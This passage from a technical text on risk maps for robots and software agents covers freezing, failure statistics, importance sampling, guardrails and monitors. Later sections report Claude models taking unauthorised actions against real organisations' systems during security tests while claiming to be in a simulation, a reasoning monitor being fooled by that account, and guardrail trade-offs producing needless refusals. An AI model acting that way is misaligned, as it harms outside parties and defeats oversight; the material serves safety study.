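| Less than 0.02 | Take no risk at all |
| Negative (each move earns a reward) | Avoid both exits forever |

When the penalty for each move is close to zero, the best policy for an agent beside the bad exit is to keep walking into a wall until a slip carries it to one side, which takes five attempts on average. An observer might mistake this behavior for a motor fault.

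A designer who sees strange behaviour near a hazard can start with these causes:

| Behaviour | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugs the edge | The model's slip probability or the failure cost is too low | Measure how often the agent slips and compare this with the model | Correct the slip probability before touching the cost |
| Takes long detours | The map counts failures twice or overstates slips | Divide the detour's extra cost by the reduction in reach probability | Remove the duplicate cost or correct the slips |
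| Freezes | The penalty is too large, or the predictions leave no safe route | Replace the predictions with recorded movements and plan again | Reduce an excessive penalty, or improve the predictions |
| Oscillates between routes | The routes cost almost the same and the estimates are noisy | Record both estimates every time the agent replans | Require a minimum gain before the agent switches |
| Fails early | Failure ends the step costs | Compare the cost of failing at once with the cost of the best route | Raise the penalty, or charge for the unfinished steps |

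The check for detours gives the failure cost that the robot's behaviour implies. Of the two routes to the charger, the longer one avoids a risk of 0.1 per cent per step, which is worth the extra steps only if the failure cost is at least 406. If the designer set the cost at 300 and the robot still takes the long route, something else in the map is causing the detour.

Suppose one of two routes is better by 0.1 and the robot's estimate of the difference has a typical error of 0.5. The robot will prefer the worse route on 42 per cent of its replans, so it may oscillate between the two many times before it makes much progress. If it changes course only when the other route looks better by at least 1, the chance of leaving the better route drops to 1.4 per cent per replan. Oscillation can also have other causes that a switching rule won't fix, such as a local minimum in a distance cost.

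### Freezing in a crowd

Freezing is hardest to diagnose around people, because they react to the robot. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot problem*, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Uncertainty about where people will move can make a robot freeze. If its estimate of each person's velocity may be wrong by half a metre per second, its prediction of where they will be in four seconds may be wrong by two metres. In a crowd, the areas where people might be soon cover the whole floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists this "uncertainty explosion" as one cause of freezing and the lack of any model of cooperation as another.

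Trautman argues in a later thesis that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem. Several people walking shoulder to shoulder towards a robot leave no gap for it. As more people enter a fixed space, the cost of the best route through them rises without limit. Yet people regularly get through such crowds by making room for each other. A planner that treats people's paths as fixed overestimates the probability of a collision if the robot moves forward.

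Trautman's planner therefore predicts the robot and the people together. It starts with a separate prediction for each and considers combinations of paths. For every pair and every time step, it multiplies the probability of a combination by

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the width of the safety margin and α, here between 0.9 and 0.99, sets its strength. With α = 0.99, a combination in which two people occupy the same spot becomes a hundred times less likely, so combinations in which both move aside gain weight. The robot then follows its own path in the most probable combination.

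Trautman warns that a robot would be aggressive and possibly dangerous if it used a simpler planner that assumed everyone would give way. With joint prediction, if a person keeps walking straight ahead, the robot treats this as evidence that they won't cooperate and goes round them.

Trautman tested the planners in 488 runs in a university cafeteria. At a density of about one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot that didn't anticipate cooperation hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. A widely used type of reactive planner failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

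*Frozone* (2020) predicts where pedestrians are likely to block the robot and steers away from those areas early, without assuming that people will cooperate. It aims to make freezing less common in crowds of up to one person per square metre. In denser crowds, according to the paper, freezing is difficult to avoid completely without people's help.

Lowering the failure cost might also get a frozen robot moving, but the robot would still overestimate the chance of a collision. It would just give less weight to all collisions, including those with people who won't move out of its way.

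### Comparing predicted and observed failures

A designer chooses the failure cost but can test the reach probabilities by counting failures. The test should group starting states by their predicted reach probability and run many trials from each group, with the same policy and horizon as the map.

Suppose the results are as follows:

| Predicted reach probability | Trials | Expected failures | Observed failures |
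| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 per cent | 3,000 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 per cent | 300 | 30 | 27 |
| 50 per cent | 100 | 50 | 38 |

The map predicted 83 failures in total and the agent had 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences in the first and last groups. If the map were right, the first group would have nine or more failures in only about 4 tests out of 1,000, and the last group would have 38 or fewer in about 1 out of 100. The map probably underestimates the risk in the states it marks as safe, which are the ones the planner will prefer.

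The designer should also vary the failure cost and the slip probability one at a time. For the walker near the drop, which slips on one move in five, multiplying the failure cost by ten should add less than two steps to the distance it keeps, while doubling the slip probability should more than triple that distance.

If the walker's distance from the hazard grows in proportion to the failure cost, the map probably contains a hand-set penalty for being near the hazard. If more frequent slips don't change the walker's behavior, the planner isn't using the slip probability. In a simulation, the designer has to change the slip probability in both the planner's model and the simulated world. Each test should also record how often the agent finishes its task, because an agent that never moves would otherwise pass.

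### What a test without failures proves

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 trials, this chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent, and smaller for any higher rate. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the designer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in n cases use 3/n as the approximate upper limit of its risk, provided n is more than 30.

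With a failure cost of 10,000, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means an expected loss of 10 per trial. If the unit is one of the robot's steps, 3,000 trials without a failure can't rule out an expected loss of 10 steps per trial, when the whole journey is only fourteen steps. Lowering this upper limit on the expected loss to 1 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the first 3,000 would raise the limit from 10 to about 16.

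The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand runs down one corridor on a dry afternoon are weak evidence of how the agent will behave in wet conditions. If the danger depends mainly on the building and the trials cover only 30 buildings, the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent trials than from 3,000, and the limit is closer to 10 per cent. If the designer retrains the agent halfway through, the count has to start again.

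An upper limit is also a poor value to use in a risk map. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95 per cent limits to be conservative can backfire in decision calculations. Suppose the agent has taken one route 3,000 times and another 300 times, with no failures on either. The upper limits give expected losses of 10 and 100, so a planner that uses them will avoid the second route only because the agent has taken it less often.

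They recommend estimating the hazard from everything already known about it and tracking the uncertainty in that estimate. Formulas presented as assumption-free are no substitute, because they can give different answers. After 3,000 trials without a failure, two common ones give estimated failure rates of 0.033 and 0.017 per cent, and so expected losses of 3.3 and 1.7.

Adding up the upper limits on risk for separate regions gives too high a limit for the whole run. Suppose every run passes through ten regions, and the agent has crossed each region 300 times without failing. The 95 per cent upper limit on the risk of failure is about 1 per cent for each region, and the ten limits add up to 10 per cent. But if the total risk were that high, the agent would almost certainly have failed at least once during testing. The correct 95 per cent limit for the whole run is about 1 per cent. *Estimating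 Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that, in general, combining such limits compounds their pessimism.

### Looking for failures where they are likely

Ordinary trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a baseline failure rate of 3.6 in 10,000 for its Go2 robot. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 trials on average to see one failure and about 280,000 to see a hundred. A test of fifty trials has less than a 2 per cent chance of producing any.

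Trials give more information about an agent's behaviour near a hazard when they start there. If a robot comes to the edge of a drop on one run in 500, 3,000 ordinary runs test its behaviour there about six times, compared with 3,000 times if every run starts at the edge. If it falls on 5 per cent of the runs that start at the edge, and normally visits the edge no more than once per run, its failure rate over ordinary runs is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000.

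*Importance sampling* applies the same correction when the dangerous region is known only roughly. Suppose 1 per cent of normal starts lie in a region where the agent fails 10 per cent of the time, and it never fails elsewhere. The true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, so 1,000 ordinary trials produce about one failure. If the tester draws half the starts from the region and half in the normal way, 1,000 trials produce about 50 failures. Each then counts as 0.02 of a failure, because trials start in the region about 50 times as often as they would in normal use.

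Because half of the starts are normal and a failure outside the chosen region counts as two, the estimate remains correct on average even if the tester chose the wrong region. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture to estimate very low error rates in language models, whose failures were also concentrated in certain regions.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the method to check a set of supposedly safe starting states. In their example, a car has to brake behind another car. The safe set came from a model that assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the cars in the test braked at only 3. At 20 metres per second, that raises the stopping distance from 25 metres to 67. A learned model found where in the set collisions were likely, and the test then concentrated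 there.

The weighted results also give an upper limit on the failure rate. In the braking example, this limit approached the true rate faster than the usual limit from ordinary trials, but it can be much looser at first. For the region with the 10 per cent failure rate, 1,000 weighted trials would give a 95 per cent limit of about 1.9 per cent, while 1,000 ordinary trials with one failure would give 0.5 per cent. The weighted limit becomes tighter only after roughly 150,000 trials. With fewer trials, importance sampling is more useful for finding failures and estimating their rate than for certifying that the rate is low.

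If nobody knows where the dangerous region is, a program can search for it. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in simulation. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while the program added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 trials with ordinary random errors, the truck never collided.

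They then tried two search methods, each with 1,000 training trials and 300 test trials. *Adaptive stress testing* trains an agent to choose errors that cause a collision and rewards it for choosing likely ones. It caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of its test trials, but it mostly found variations on a similar pattern, and the errors were very unlikely. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* repeatedly retrains a generator on the error patterns that brought the vehicles closest together. It caused only nine collisions, but they were more varied and came from much more likely errors.

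Avoiding four of those nine collisions would have required braking harder than the truck could. The other five were avoidable, and Warner and colleagues attribute them to the planner. There were also ten near misses, in which a collision was at some point less than 1.5 seconds away. Near misses are useful in a test because they show where the safety margin is small before anything has failed.

A failure rate from a search does not belong in a risk map. The 94.6 per cent measures how well the search finds failures. The truck's failure rate under ordinary errors was too low for 2,000 trials to detect. To estimate that rate, the tester would have to weight each collision by how likely the errors that led to it are in normal use.

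## Risk maps for agents that act through software

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the commands it writes, such as running a database query or sending an email. These commands are *tool calls*. The agent's states are made up of files, accounts and conversations, so the nearest equivalent to physical distance from a hazard is the number of actions left before an effect that nobody can undo.

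An agent that acts through software is often one action away from a failure. A robot in the middle of a room needs several bad moves to reach a drop, but an agent with an administrator's password can delete a database from almost any state. The transition probabilities for software actions are also largely unknown. A designer can measure how often a robot slips, but the same script may do different things on two machines, and the agent sees only part of the system it is changing.

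Whether an effect is irreversible can depend on something outside the command. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives "deleted unique data without backup" as an example of an irreversible action, but the same deletion can be reversed if a backup exists. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility, with rules that also account for what each call is asked to do. A guard based on these ratings stopped the relevant action for approval in all 29 attack runs, compared with 18 for a rule that only separates reading from writing. It added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The ratings are less certain, since only 75 of the 148 ratings that a reviewer approved with AI help matched the published ones.

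### Cleaning up a database

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old test records. In 2 of every 100 runs, the agent connects to the live customer database by mistake and deletes real records. Rebuilding them by hand costs 100,000, while restoring them from a backup costs 2,000. A permission check on deletions blocks nine in ten mistaken deletions.

| Precautions | Reach probability | Failure cost | Risk-map entry |
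| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 per cent | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Backup | 2 per cent | 2,000 | 40 |
| Permission check | 0.2 per cent | 100,000 | 200 |
| Both | 0.2 per cent | 2,000 | 4 |

The backup lowers the failure cost, and the check lowers the reach probability. The entry of 40 for a backup alone assumes that every restore works. If one in twenty fails, the average failure cost is 6,900 and the entry rises to 138. Most of the 138 comes from failed restores, so the company should test a restore before the clean-up. Restoring an old backup can also erase orders placed since it was made. In experiments with files and small databases, Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depended on what the backup had captured and what had changed afterwards.

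*CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, builds the backup into the tool. Before dropping a database, the tool saves its structure and every row, because they can't be reconstructed afterward. Emails and payments can't be undone with a backup, so the designer has to rely on lowering their reach probability.

An agent can continue its task after a call fails a permission check. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests each call against formal rules and, when a call breaks them, searches for an edited version that keeps the user's intention and provably satisfies the rules. In the clean-up example, that might be a deletion restricted to test records.

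The agent can also use the map to decide when to stop and ask. Suppose asking a colleague removes the risk but carries a penalty of 50 for lost time. With only the imperfect backup, the entry is 138, so the agent should ask. Adding the check lowers the entry to 14, so the agent should carry on. But asking "Shall I proceed?" achieves little if the colleague can't tell which database the agent is connected to. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of agents in risky situations, therefore grades a request for confirmation by whether the answer would resolve the risk.

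### Estimating the probability from recorded runs

The 2 per cent in the example is invented. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) estimates such figures from 357 recorded runs of an agent on 40 simulated office tasks. It describes the agent's state by the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The paper counts how often one level follows another and uses the resulting transition table to calculate the probability of a violation within a given number of steps.

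In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second level, "mild", had an 85 per cent probability of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the probability was below 5 per cent from every level. When all the tasks were pooled, "mild" looked more dangerous than "critical", at 46 per cent compared with 30 per cent. The type of task affects the transitions, so a state description that omits it isn't Markov, and a separate table was fitted for each type.

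Their monitor caught 94.7 per cent of violations in test runs and raised false alarms on 11.8 per cent of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 per cent, with false alarms on 38.2 per cent. But flagging every communication and data-handling run at the start, based on task type alone, would do about as well as the monitor, catching 97 per cent of violations with false alarms on 12 per cent of safe runs. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157 runs.

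The violations also result partly from the labels. An agent that reads sensitive data and then sends an email can count as a violator even if it removed the sensitive parts before sending, because the labels don't depend on what the email contains.

In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) use a similar model to warn an agent when its probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In simulated household tasks, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent while preserving 80 per cent of the original task completion. The researchers also derive how many recorded runs would guarantee a given accuracy. That number was prohibitive for their driving tests, so they used 30 runs per scenario and claim no such guarantee for those tests.

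### Predicting what an action will do

Counting past runs provides little information about an unrecorded action. Several guardrails instead use a *world model*, which predicts how an action will change the agent's surroundings.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the world model. It reads the screen, the task, the safety policies and the proposed action, and describes the action's likely consequences, both immediately and later in the task. A rule converts any predicted policy violations into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent gets an explanation and has to propose a different action. In one example, an agent gets a project running by changing the computer's main Python version, but this breaks other software that depends on the old version.

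With SafePred, the share of tasks that complied with policy rose from 87 to 99 per cent on one benchmark and from 55 to 98 per cent on another. Task success also rose. But in *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) later ran SafePred on four other benchmarks, where it intervened in only 15 to 38 per cent of unsafe runs and took 7 to 19 seconds per call. They were testing a competitor to their own system, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the first results don't carry over to other tasks.

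Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, predict the next screen of a phone in words. Their model answered 76 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83 per cent for people. They score a guarded agent by

α × (share of high-risk tasks completed) + (1 − α) × (share of low-risk tasks refused)

A lower score is better. With α = 0.8, a harmful completion counts as much as four needless refusals, and SeerGuard reduced one agent's score from 0.347 to 0.135. The scores for different values of α imply that harmful completions fell from 43 to 13 per cent, while needless refusals rose from almost none to 17 per cent.

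Whether that is a good trade depends on how common high-risk tasks are. If they make up 1 task in 100, the guard prevents about 31 harmful completions in 10,000 tasks and causes about 1,700 needless refusals, or about 55 for each harmful completion prevented. That rate may be worthwhile for bank transfers but probably not for calendar entries.

### Recovering instead of refusing

Most guardrails can only block an action, which does not help a car that is already heading for an obstacle. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety filter for language-model agents that also supplies a replacement action. The filter uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with a safety margin measured in the outside world instead of in the text. For a shopping agent, the margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart.

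Suppose the budget is $50, the cart holds $90 of goods, and the agent can remove two more items before checkout. If the two most expensive items cost $15 each, the lowest possible total is $60, so the value is −10 and the state is irrecoverable. A filter that checked only the latest removal would not flag this, because that removal lowered the total.

ReGuard is a guardrail built from a small language model, trained by trial and error in a simulator with the discounted safety update described earlier. In a driving simulation described to the model in text, it reached the goal without a failure on 77 per cent of runs, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-5 with its thinking set to the minimum and 85 per cent for a controller with access to the exact state. But ReGuard identified only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own recovery attempts would fail, so it overestimated its ability to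 recover. In the shopping test it kept seven out of eight carts within budget, the same as GPT-4o without special training.

The method needs a simulator that shows when harm has occurred. Such a simulator is easy to build for a shopping cart and much harder to build for a company's network.

Karnik and Bansal apply the same theory to text in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025). Their failure set consists of harmful responses, and the state is the model's internal representation of the text so far. The backward reachable tube contains the prompts and partial responses that lead to a harmful response whatever the controller does.

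### More prediction is not always safer

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with no predictions, agents that could choose to consult a world model, and agents whose actions had to pass the model's check. The table shows scores out of 100 on a benchmark of digital office work.

| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: no prediction | Completion: enforced |
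| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Optional predictions made two of the four agents less safe. Enforced checks made all four safer here but used 6.3 times as much text processing. On simulated household tasks, they increased the share of tasks completed safely for only one of the four agents.

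The researchers then replaced the predictions for the Qwen agent with irrelevant text. Its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, and its completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, safety reached 90 and completion fell to 14. Some of the apparent benefit of prediction must come from interrupting the agent, since an agent that does less also breaks fewer rules. Tests of predictive guardrails should therefore include a version with scrambled predictions.

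The predictions got worse for steps further ahead. Several models missed many more of the risks beyond the first step, even where their overall accuracy held up. Because most steps are harmless, a model can miss the dangerous ones and still be accurate overall.

### Misjudging what is within reach

In 2026, several models misjudged which systems their actions could affect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

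If an agent is certain that it is in a simulation, its risk map shows zero for every real system, but if it is only nearly certain, the risk can still be large. For example, if an action would do 100,000 of damage to a real system, a 5 per cent chance that the system is real gives an expected damage of 5,000, which is ample reason to stop and check.

The company's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. The later assessment found this explanation too generous. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they weren't. When separate copies of the model were shown the same evidence without the task history, they were much more likely to conclude that the surroundings were real.

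Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the system was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A better estimate of reachability would therefore not have been enough, because the model also gave too little weight to the harm. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the test covered it.

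In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. One monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Designers should therefore use the network's actual settings, rather than the agent's account of them, to estimate what the agent can reach. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation isn't always available. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access before it took unauthorised actions.

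### Likelihood and severity scores from a model

Many systems ask a language model to rate risk directly. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) grades an agent's tool calls from 3 for no risk down to 0 for a likely severe outcome. A likely mild outcome and a possible severe one both get 1, but nobody has justified treating them as equally risky. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) has a model give each call a score between 0 and 1, with four bands from "low" to "critical".

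The objection is that these numbers are uncalibrated. Nothing ensures that calls with a likelihood score of 0.05 lead to failure 5 per cent of the time, and a severity score has no unit. Small errors in the risk per call also add up over a long task. Measured error rates support the objection. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* compares seven methods on tasks with hidden malicious instructions and reports false alarms on 37 to 90 per cent of harmless cases and misses on 4 to 48 per cent of risky ones.

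One reply is that risk assessment has never depended on calibrated probabilities. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) notes that assessors in other fields assign likelihood scores from evidence and professional judgement. Its method starts every likelihood at 1 and lowers it only for precautions that someone has taken. This approach is reasonable for comparing precautions, but experts' use of rough scores doesn't make a language model's scores accurate.

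A guardrail needs only a score that ranks dangerous calls above safe ones, because the designer can set the threshold from data. A score of 0.3 needn't mean a 30 per cent chance of harm. Lin and colleagues set the threshold this way for DreamGuard, a small network that scores each call in about 25 milliseconds. They record the highest score in each of a set of safe runs, then choose a threshold that only a small share of those runs would exceed. With 200 safe runs and a 5 per cent target, the threshold is the 191st lowest of the recorded scores.

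This controls the rate of false alarms only on tasks similar to those used to set the thresholds, and it does not control the rate of missed failures. On the benchmark used to set its thresholds, DreamGuard caught 96 per cent of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 4 per cent of safe ones. With the same thresholds on another benchmark, it caught 77 per cent of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 29 per cent of safe ones.

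Designers can often base severity on records instead of a model's opinion. *POLAR* (2026) uses declared facts about each tool to calculate how far a call can be undone. An action with an exact inverse gets full credit, one that can be compensated for at a loss gets less, and one with an effect outside the system gets none. For the database, the designer can check whether a backup exists and when somebody last restored from it.

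Ranking calls by their scores is enough to decide which ones to block, but deciding whether to ask a question with a cost of 50 requires a probability of failure. The designer has to estimate that probability by counting how often calls with similar scores fail. Running the agent on a copy of the database keeps those failures from damaging the live data. The failure rate on the copy may still differ from the rate on the live system, especially if the agent can tell which one it is using. In Anthropic's replication, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.
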